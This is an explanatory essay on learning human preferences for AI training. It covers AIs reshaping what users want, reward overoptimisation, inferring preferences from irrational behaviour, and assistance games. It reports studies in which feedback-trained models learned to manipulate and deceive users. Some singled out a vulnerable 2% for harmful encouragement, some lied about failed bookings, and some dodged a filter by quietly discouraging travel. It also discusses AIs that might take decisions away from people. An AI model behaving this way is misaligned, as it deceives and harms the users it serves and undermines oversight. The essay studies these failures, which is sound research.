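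Developers could ask some of the people affected by a chatbot's output to rate it. For example, a colleague who receives an email that a chatbot helped to write could rate the email, if both sender and recipient consent. This would catch some manipulation, but not manipulation the recipient doesn't notice. The recipient's approval is also no more decisive than the sender's, since an employee may dislike an accurate account of their poor work.

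Labellers with no stake in the conversation could instead judge how an answer treats the absent person. They would know only what the user said, though, and a man who wants his sister's half of the house may not mention that she is ill. Showing labellers both sides of the same quarrel would help them notice what each person leaves out. The developer could then train a separate score for harm to other people and set a limit on it, as Dai and colleagues did for unsafe answers, so that the user's satisfaction couldn't offset that harm.

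## What if the AI changes the preferences it is meant to serve?

These voting rules all take people's preferences as given, but a chatbot that talks to someone every day may change them. Suppose the man with the distant partner is now single and wants to meet someone new, and developers train his chatbot to maximise how satisfied he is a year from now. The chatbot could help him meet people, or it could gradually persuade him that dating is humiliating and that its own company is enough. If the persuasion works, he will sincerely rate his year highly.

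Waiting for a later rating increases a chatbot's incentive to change what the user wants. Such a change usually takes time to make and benefits the chatbot only afterwards, so a chatbot trained only on an immediate rating has little to gain from it. Hindsight feedback can correct the user's mistakes about the facts, but if the chatbot has changed what the user wants, the later rating will reflect the changed preferences.

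### A reward function that can change

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can affect $\theta$ as well as the outside world, so the model needs the probability

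$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

of reaching a new situation $s_{t+1}$ and a new state of mind $\theta_{t+1}$ after the AI takes action $a_t$. Two states of mind can score the same event differently. Often no policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach, and a developer then has to decide whose scores count.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding. To see how they differ, suppose the man rates a month of his present life at 5 and would rate a month with only the chatbot for company at 2. After the chatbot has changed him, he would rate a month of his old life at 3 and a month with only the chatbot at 9. The change takes one month, which he still rates by his old standards. The table gives the totals for a year, assuming he would not have changed on his own.

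| Objective | Whose ratings count | Leave him as he is | Change him | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His own, month by month | 60 | 101 | Change |
| Final reward | His self at the end, for the whole year | 60 | 108 | Change |
| Initial reward | His self at the start, for the whole year | 60 | 24 | Leave |
| Natural shifts reward | The self he would have been without the AI | 60 | 24 | Leave |
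| Constrained real-time reward | His own, but the AI must not alter how his preferences develop | 60 | Forbidden | Leave |
| Myopic reward | His own, for the current month only | 5 | 2 | Leave |
| Privileged reward, old self chosen | A self the designer considers correct | 60 | 24 | Leave |
| Privileged reward, new self chosen | A self the designer considers correct | 36 | 108 | Change |
| ParetoUD | Every self, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | Allowed | Forbidden | Leave |

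Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods already make this choice implicitly. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time come closest to real-time reward. Standard RLHF resembles final reward, because labellers judge an answer after it has affected them.

With real-time reward, the result depends on the horizon, meaning how far ahead training counts rewards. Over one month, changing the man scores 2 and leaving him alone scores 5. Over two months, changing him scores 11 and leaving him alone scores 10. A stronger objection from his old self would only delay this. If he rated the first month at −100, changing him would still score higher over 28 months. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two possible selves and an irreversible change. If the average reward is higher after the change than it could be without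 it, real-time reward favours the change once the horizon is long enough.

A short horizon has its own problems. A system that looks only one step ahead will keep serving clickbait, because it accounts for the immediate rise in engagement but not the later loss of the user's trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A system with a very short horizon also can't learn to help in ways that take time, such as teaching someone a difficult subject.

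### Why leaving people alone is not enough

Most of the objectives in the table protect the man from the chatbot, but adopting one of them could also block beneficial changes. A woman with severe social anxiety rates her life at home at 5 and would rate a life full of colleagues and parties at 2, because the thought frightens her. After successful therapy, she would rate that social life at 9. Her numbers are the same as the man's, so the objectives that protect him would deny her the therapy. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics can be identical for manipulation and welcome help.

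Some of the protective objectives can also cause harm. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that maximises his initial reward will push him into poetry. If he finds that he hates it, the AI will keep pushing, because only his original ambition counts. Maximising initial reward can also lock people into their existing preferences. If someone believes in conspiracy theories when the developer records his preferences, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will try to restore his belief if he starts to doubt them.

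Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids these failures. It permits a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as having no AI. But a policy is ruled out if even one of those selves rates it lower, so in difficult cases the AI may be unable to do anything.

They conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their small invented examples show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the developer knows every possible self and what would turn one into another. Real developers know neither, and it isn't obvious what "no AI" means for someone who has already asked a chatbot for advice.

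### What models learned from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on users' ratings leads it to influence the people who give them. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models in four settings.

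| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a user's wish to take drugs, steal or be violent | To encourage the behaviour, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
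| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users reward good advice and a small minority reward encouragement of their harmful plans. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged those plans, while giving everyone else good advice.

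Suppose, for example, that the vulnerable 2% rate encouragement at +1 and good advice at −1, and everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.96, and encouraging everyone earns −0.96. Encouraging only the 2% and giving everyone else good advice earns 1.00. The extra 0.04 comes entirely from treating vulnerable people badly, and a company could easily overlook it in its figures.

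The safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training often helped, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to discourage users from travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

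Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the test scores without making the model much safer in the therapy setting.

These experiments are good evidence that training can teach a model to exploit weaknesses in feedback, but weaker evidence that it would change what people want. The users in the therapy setting already wanted encouragement, and those booking a trip were deceived. The advice setting comes closest to changing preferences, because its users were undecided, but the researchers admit that its assumption that harmful acts turn out pleasantly is unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on up to ten turns was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm, so the argument about long horizons is still mainly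 theoretical.

### What later work adds

Real users' feedback can also mislead training, as it seems to have done in OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a milder case, in which developers trained a chatbot to earn "love" reactions, which users tend to give as they end a conversation. The chatbot therefore began saying "bye!" more often, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version trained hardest for these reactions repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

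There is little direct evidence on whether AI changes people's values in ordinary use. In feedback that users gave Anthropic between late 2024 and late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found a growing share of conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user. They could not identify the cause, but it may be a change in who gives feedback. They found no confirmed case in which Claude had distorted someone's value judgements, but they could detect one only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation.

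Experiments that measure people before and after a conversation can detect harm that users don't notice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes such experiments with participants in the US, the UK and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The researchers measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether people's beliefs and decisions change. This matters because a model can try to manipulate someone and fail, or change their mind without any obvious trick.

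### When is it legitimate to change what someone wants?

Teachers and therapists change people's preferences too. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out that societies do this deliberately, for example when schools teach tolerance or health services try to reduce people's desire to smoke. They argue that developers should control how AI influences preferences, because preventing all influence is impossible.

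A person's approval afterwards doesn't rule out manipulation, because successful manipulation makes people approve of the result. If a chatbot manipulates a man into giving up on dating, he may still rate his new life 9 out of 10. Asking about his second-order desires (what he wants to want) wouldn't help if the chatbot had changed those as well.

Another test is whether the person agreed to the change beforehand. This suits therapy, where a patient may ask to become less afraid, but it is too strict for education, because a teenager can't give informed consent to loving poetry before knowing what that is like.

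A third approach looks at how the change came about. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, defines manipulation as exploiting people's thoughts or feelings mainly for the designer's purposes. It accepts influence that serves the person's own goals, is transparent and allows informed refusal. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to persuade whether or not this helps people find the truth, with Socratic inquiry, in which people change their minds by examining their own reasons.

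Unlike the numbers, this approach distinguishes the two cases. The anxious woman asked for help, knows what her therapist is trying to do and can stop at any time. The man wanted a partner, and the chatbot worked against that goal without telling him. This approach seems the best of the three tests, but it is difficult to apply from a transcript because a chatbot could ask a series of questions that sound open but all lead to the same answer.

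It also matters who gains from the change. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves people's wishes towards its own objectives and then appears to be serving those wishes. A company that sells companionship by subscription would profit from the man's change in preferences. That profit is a reason to check whether the change is legitimate, but it doesn't make the change illegitimate, since language schools also profit when their students come to love a language.

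### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for often recommending inaction. They propose that an AI try to maximise a person's well-being within five limits. Each limit could fail if a developer used it alone.

| Limit | What it requires | How it could fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | A person's urges, goals, identity and values should not conflict too much | The chatbot could end the conflict by talking the man out of wanting a partner |
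| Reflective endorsement | The person should not later wish that things had gone differently | A changed person may approve of the change |
| Bounded influence | Preferences should stay close to what they would have been otherwise | It could prevent recovery from an addiction |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual mistakes behind a person's preferences should not get worse | Flattery can change preferences without any factual mistake |
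| Empowerment | When the AI is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open | Someone who wants to make a lasting commitment may want fewer options |

They write the limit on total influence as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right) \le B$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline $\pi_0$, and $B$ is the most influence allowed. Suppose the man would otherwise want to spend four evenings a week with other people. With the chatbot, he wants three after one month, two after two months and one after three. The distances are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, so a limit of 5 would rule the policy out however satisfied he became.

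The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is no AI, successful therapy for the anxious woman would also exceed the limit. Kanwal and Tran accept that this baseline is unsuitable for problems such as addiction, and suggest comparing an AI teacher with a human tutor rather than with no AI. Similarly, a developer could compare an AI therapist with a good human one, so that ordinary recovery wouldn't count as excess influence, but someone would then have to decide which therapists are good. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and the limits for others to choose, and they ran no experiments.

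### Paternalism and the right to refuse

Paternalism means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good. If the man has asked only for comfort, a chatbot that withholds reassurance for his own good is being paternalistic. People usually know more about their own lives than a chatbot does, and many would say they have a right to make their own mistakes. A company that trains a chatbot to improve users' lives must also adopt some view of a good life, and millions of those users may not share it.

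When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the model nearly always justified harmful advice in that reasoning as good for the user. The reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the reply, but it shows that a stated concern for someone's welfare is also a poor safeguard.

Anderson and colleagues reply that a well-being mode should be optional. They propose letting users choose among three roles: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. When the chatbot disagrees, it should briefly explain why, citing the user's stated goals or the evidence. The user could always overrule it, change the goal or switch modes. Companies would have to disclose what each mode is trained to maximise. If the man kept asking for reassurance, the chatbot could point out the pattern and ask whether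 he wanted a different kind of help.

This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. A person who asks for a coach has agreed to some discomfort, but Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and wording still steer people, and say that someone should audit these design choices. More people would probably choose a mode called "supportive" than the same mode called "challenging", and many would never open the settings. The people who rely most on reassurance may also be the least likely to choose a coach.

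Consenting to an AI coach also doesn't stop it from changing what the user wants. Anderson and colleagues suggest reduced regret as one measure of success, but a coach can reduce regret by lowering the user's expectations. Measuring progress towards the goals the user stated at the start would make this harder, but it could hold the user to goals they have good reason to abandon.

Letting users overrule their AI assistant raises a similar problem. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to order fast food. If she can always overrule it, her earlier instruction has no force when she wanted it to work. If she can't, the assistant is enforcing a wish she may no longer have. For fast food, a waiting period she agreed to in advance would be a reasonable compromise, because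 it gives a craving time to pass while leaving her free to change her mind. It would offer less protection against an assistant that had spent months changing what she wanted.

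## Can lasting preferences be recovered from human data, and what follows if they are not?

Alice's assistant has to guess which of her two instructions shows what she really wants. That would be hard even if nothing had influenced her preferences. Suppose a woman eats cake every night and says every morning that she wishes she hadn't. She may love cake and express regret only because people expect it, or she may care more about her health but have a weak will. A reward model that captured her lasting preferences would give a cake recipe a high score in the first case, but in the second it would give a higher score to a reply that helped her stop.

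Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that her behaviour alone can't settle the question. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what she values, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into actions and includes all her biases and lapses. Together they produce her policy $\pi$, meaning what she does in every situation:

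$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only $\pi$. Every possible $R$ is compatible with $\pi$, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever $R$ is. The woman's behaviour, including what she says, therefore fits all of these descriptions.

| What she values | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| Eating cake and saying what people expect | She plans perfectly |
| Her health | She is sincere each morning and gives in each night |
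| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine |
| Doing exactly what she does | She takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward |
| Avoiding cake and defying expectations | She makes the worst possible choice every time |

Watching her for longer would not help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. If she throws the cake away on Sunday, she may value her health and be protecting herself from temptation, or she may love cake and be keeping up appearances.

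### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A program that contains $p$ and $R$ can compute $\pi$ with little extra code, so no explanation can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. The fixed routine takes only a few more lines than $\pi$, and so does a reward of 1 for whatever $\pi$ does. These absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the cake lover's values and her planner adds only two minus signs, so we can't even use simplicity to tell whether she loves cake or hates it.

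Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation would be more complicated than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the strength of every bias, and people disagree about what counts as a mistake. The comparison also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is shortest.

An AI that made no assumptions about the planner could do great harm, because whatever it did, some reward function would fit the person's behaviour and make the AI's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

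### Assumptions that could settle it

People constantly infer one another's preferences and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others value and what counts as a mistake, which they could not have learned from observation alone. The theorem therefore still allows an observer who makes such assumptions to infer preferences.

An observer could start with an assumption about how people make mistakes, usually that errors are random and become rarer as the difference in value grows, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the woman eats cake on 29 nights out of 30, the formula gives cake an advantage of $\ln 29$, or about 3.4, so a persistent weakness would look like a strong preference.

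Allowing for impatience changes the conclusion. Suppose she values the pleasure of cake at 2 and avoiding the later harm at 5, but at night she triples the weight of immediate pleasure. She compares 6 with 5 and eats the cake, although by her own values she ends up 3 worse off. Researchers have built models that infer preferences and specific biases of this kind together. But someone who valued the pleasure at 6 and had no bias would make the same choice, so the observer still has to assume something about the bias.

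Another reply is to use stated judgements as well as choices. Her regret would then count as evidence that she values her health, especially if she also paid for a course to help her stop. Most people would interpret her this way, and it seems reasonable. But speech is behaviour too, so the observer must assume that she is sincere. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions.

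Researchers could instead learn the error model from data by giving people tasks with known goals, recording their mistakes and using the pattern to interpret other choices. This assumes that people make similar mistakes in laboratory tasks and in everyday choices, such as whether to eat cake.

Looking at how someone reaches a decision might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who stays in the game with a strong hand. If she worked out the odds from her cards, she wants the money. If she stayed in because her opponent's confidence convinced her that he would win, she wants to lose to him. She acts the same way in both cases, but her reasoning shows which motive she has. Reading that reasoning from her brain would require knowing what the brain's signals mean.

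### Do people label outcomes or decisions?

Developers face a smaller version of this problem when they interpret preference labels. If labellers compare behaviour that lasts several steps, developers usually assume that they prefer whichever example has the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Their measure, called regret, has nothing to do with feeling sorry. In a task without chance events, the regret of a segment of behaviour $\sigma$ is

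$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at each step and $V^*(s)$ is the most reward anyone could still earn from situation $s$. Regret is zero if every decision was the best available.

One of their examples compares two short clips, the first of a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet and the second of a car escaping a likely crash with a scrape. Suppose the expected future reward is 10 for a safe car and −50 for a car about to crash, and a scrape has a reward of −1. The first clip has a total reward of 0 and a regret of $10-(0-50)=60$. The second has a total reward of −1 and a regret of $9-(-1+10)=0$. The clip of the car about to crash therefore ranks higher by total reward but lower by regret.

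Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels based on regret, covering every possible pair of segments, are enough to identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Labels based on total reward can be insufficient in three situations.

Recovery can fail when choices involve risk. Suppose a safe choice pays 0 and a gamble pays either −10 or a prize, with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. A labeller who compares outcomes without error will rank the prize first, the safe choice second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so these labels can't show whether to gamble. Hindsight feedback could have the same weakness if evaluators consider only how things turned out. A labeller who judges the decision instead of its outcome would prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even after seeing it lose.

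Another failure arises when conversations can end at different times. Labels comparing excerpts of equal length are the same whether each message adds or subtracts 1 point. But subtracting a point encourages a chatbot to finish quickly, while adding one encourages it to keep talking forever.

The third concerns single steps, the usual case for language models. If people label these steps by their immediate reward, the labels contain no information about how much weight to give the future, which is a serious gap for anyone trying to learn lasting preferences.

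To test whether regret or total reward better describes people's choices, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each road square had its own penalty. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 labels from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for total reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made.

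That is a modest improvement, but agents trained with the regret model on small sets of labels reached near-optimal play more often. With large sets, both models did well. The researchers could run this test because they had chosen the goal and told participants what it was, which nobody can do for a person's values. The regret model also assumes that labellers can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely where people lack expertise, and few labellers could be confident about whether a stranger should leave his partner.

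*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people label by regret but developers assume they label by total reward. In a task without chance events, the developers would infer each step's true reward plus the change in $V^*$. That change is a potential-based bonus of the kind Ng and colleagues studied, so with perfect data the mistake would not alter the best policy. But comparing segments of equal length cannot determine a constant added to every step's reward, and the wrong constant could again make an agent prolong its task or rush to end it.

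Developers can also try to change how people label. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed participants the calculated regret or total reward, trained them to use one of these measures, or reworded the question. The first two methods brought labels close to the intended preference model. Rewording worked only in some settings, and trained participants did not always carry the method over to a new task, possibly because it was tiring. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the choice between regret and total reward matters little for most current language-model training, which treats each answer as one step, but they expect it to matter more for longer tasks.

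### How a wrong score makes behaviour worse

If a reward model's scores don't match what people want, the damage depends partly on how hard developers optimise against it. The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

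Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ governs the early improvement and $\beta$ the later decline. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, best-of-N sampling gives the largest gain, 1.25, at a distance of 2.5. That corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At a distance of 5, the whole gain has disappeared. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

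Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from, such as extremely long ones. Random errors in the proxy would not explain it. If those errors were normally distributed and varied as much as true quality, each extra point of proxy score would still raise true quality by half a point.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of people's. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation.

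More recent work measures how much extra labels help. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive an approximate limit on the improvement that $M$ comparisons can support:

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\, K\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed divergence from the starting policy. If $K$ isn't the limiting factor, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by only about 40%. The formula fitted the results well in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. A formula using $\ln M$ without the square root fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for its exact form. Developers should let a policy drift further only as the logarithm of the number of labels grows.

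All these experiments treated a model's judgements as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any difference between what labellers choose and what they intend. The cake eater's problem is this difference, so more records of her choices would not solve it.

### What reward models score highly, word by word

Developers can also look for errors in a reward model before training with it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nearly all from the top twenty of a public ranking. They had each model score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment that a language model handles as one unit, and each model had about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

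The smallest model gave high scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope". It scored both "blacks" and "pathologist" at −9.25, near the bottom and close to "killers" at −9.31. Christian and colleagues found that references to groups such as Black people, Jews and gay people systematically received low scores across the ten models. They suggest that training for harmlessness may be the cause. If labellers reject hateful answers that mention a group, a reward model could learn to penalise the mention as well as the hatred.

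The models also overvalued common words. Changing the question from positive to negative altered how finely they distinguished between answers, much as framing affects people. Models trained for similar purposes ranked words very differently, so developers can't assume that one can safely replace another.

One-word answers are unlike most text that reward models are trained to score, so these rankings may not predict scores for ordinary replies. However, the researchers found similar biases in longer sequences, which they produced by searching for extreme scores. Strong optimisation also tends to find unusual text, so odd scores on such text can matter even if labellers would never have seen it.

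### Can developers make errors less damaging?

One precaution is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose three models give a strange answer scores of 4, 4 and −2, and an ordinary answer 1.5 each. The strange answer has the higher average, but the ordinary one wins if the developer compares their lowest scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports that such ensembles can reduce overoptimisation, though one of the studies it cites found that they do not eliminate it. The main objection is that models fitted to the same labels can share the same mistake. If every label treats the cake eater's choices as her preference, all the models will do the same, and there will be no disagreement to reveal the mistake.

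In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The penalty limited the damage but did not let the policy improve more for the same amount of drift, although the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings. Collecting fresh labels during training looks more promising. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into $k$ rounds, with new labels each time, adds $\beta d\ln k$ to the final gold score. Fresh labels would still contain any mistake that labellers consistently make.

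### Keeping the AI unsure of what people want

An AI could also treat the reward as something it doesn't fully know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this as a game, now often called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share a reward function but only the person knows its parameters, $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates it based on what the person does.

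Suppose a shopping assistant assigns a 60% probability that the woman loves cake and a 40% probability that she wants to stop. Ordering a cake is worth 1 if she loves it and −2 if she wants to stop, so its expected value is −0.2. Not ordering is worth 0. Asking her first subtracts 0.1 but leads to the right choice if she answers truthfully, so its expected value is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the assistant asks. Once the probability that she loves cake exceeds 95%, ordering without asking has the higher expected value. A bad model of human error could push the probability past that point when the evidence doesn't justify it.

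Uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the assistant will respect her choices either. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an AI that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from them. If the assistant concluded that she valued her health but would always give in to temptation, it could score higher by making her decisions for her.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the main philosophical objection, which is that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function someone has, but not about whether they have one. If the woman's health and her enjoyment can't be measured on a common scale, no amount of questioning will reveal an exchange rate between them. The original game also treats $\theta$ as fixed, so it leaves out preferences that change.

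Assistance games are also hard to solve in practice. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work mostly used tiny grid worlds with about ten or fewer reward parameters, while its own Minecraft-like environment allows about $10^{400}$ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game that in the long run achieve at least about 63% of the reward of the best joint strategy. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong.

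### Following the norms of a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should meet the standards appropriate to its role rather than match an individual's preferences. For a general-purpose chatbot, these are the standards of a good assistant. On this view, preference labels are still useful as evidence of what those standards require, but not as a record of anyone's true reward function.

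This could make the cake eater easier to help. An assistant on a baking site could give her the recipe she asked for, while a health coach she had hired to help her stop eating cake could remind her of that goal. Neither would have to work out what she ultimately values. People already hold doctors, teachers and shop assistants to different standards, and developers could start from those.

The main objection is that somebody has to decide what the standards are. A company might decide that a good shopping assistant sells more cake. Established roles also offer limited guidance for a chatbot that may act as cook, friend and health adviser in the same conversation. And a good assistant usually pays attention to what people want. When the woman asks for a recipe at midnight after telling the chatbot every morning that she wants to stop, the chatbot still has to decide which request to take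 more seriously.
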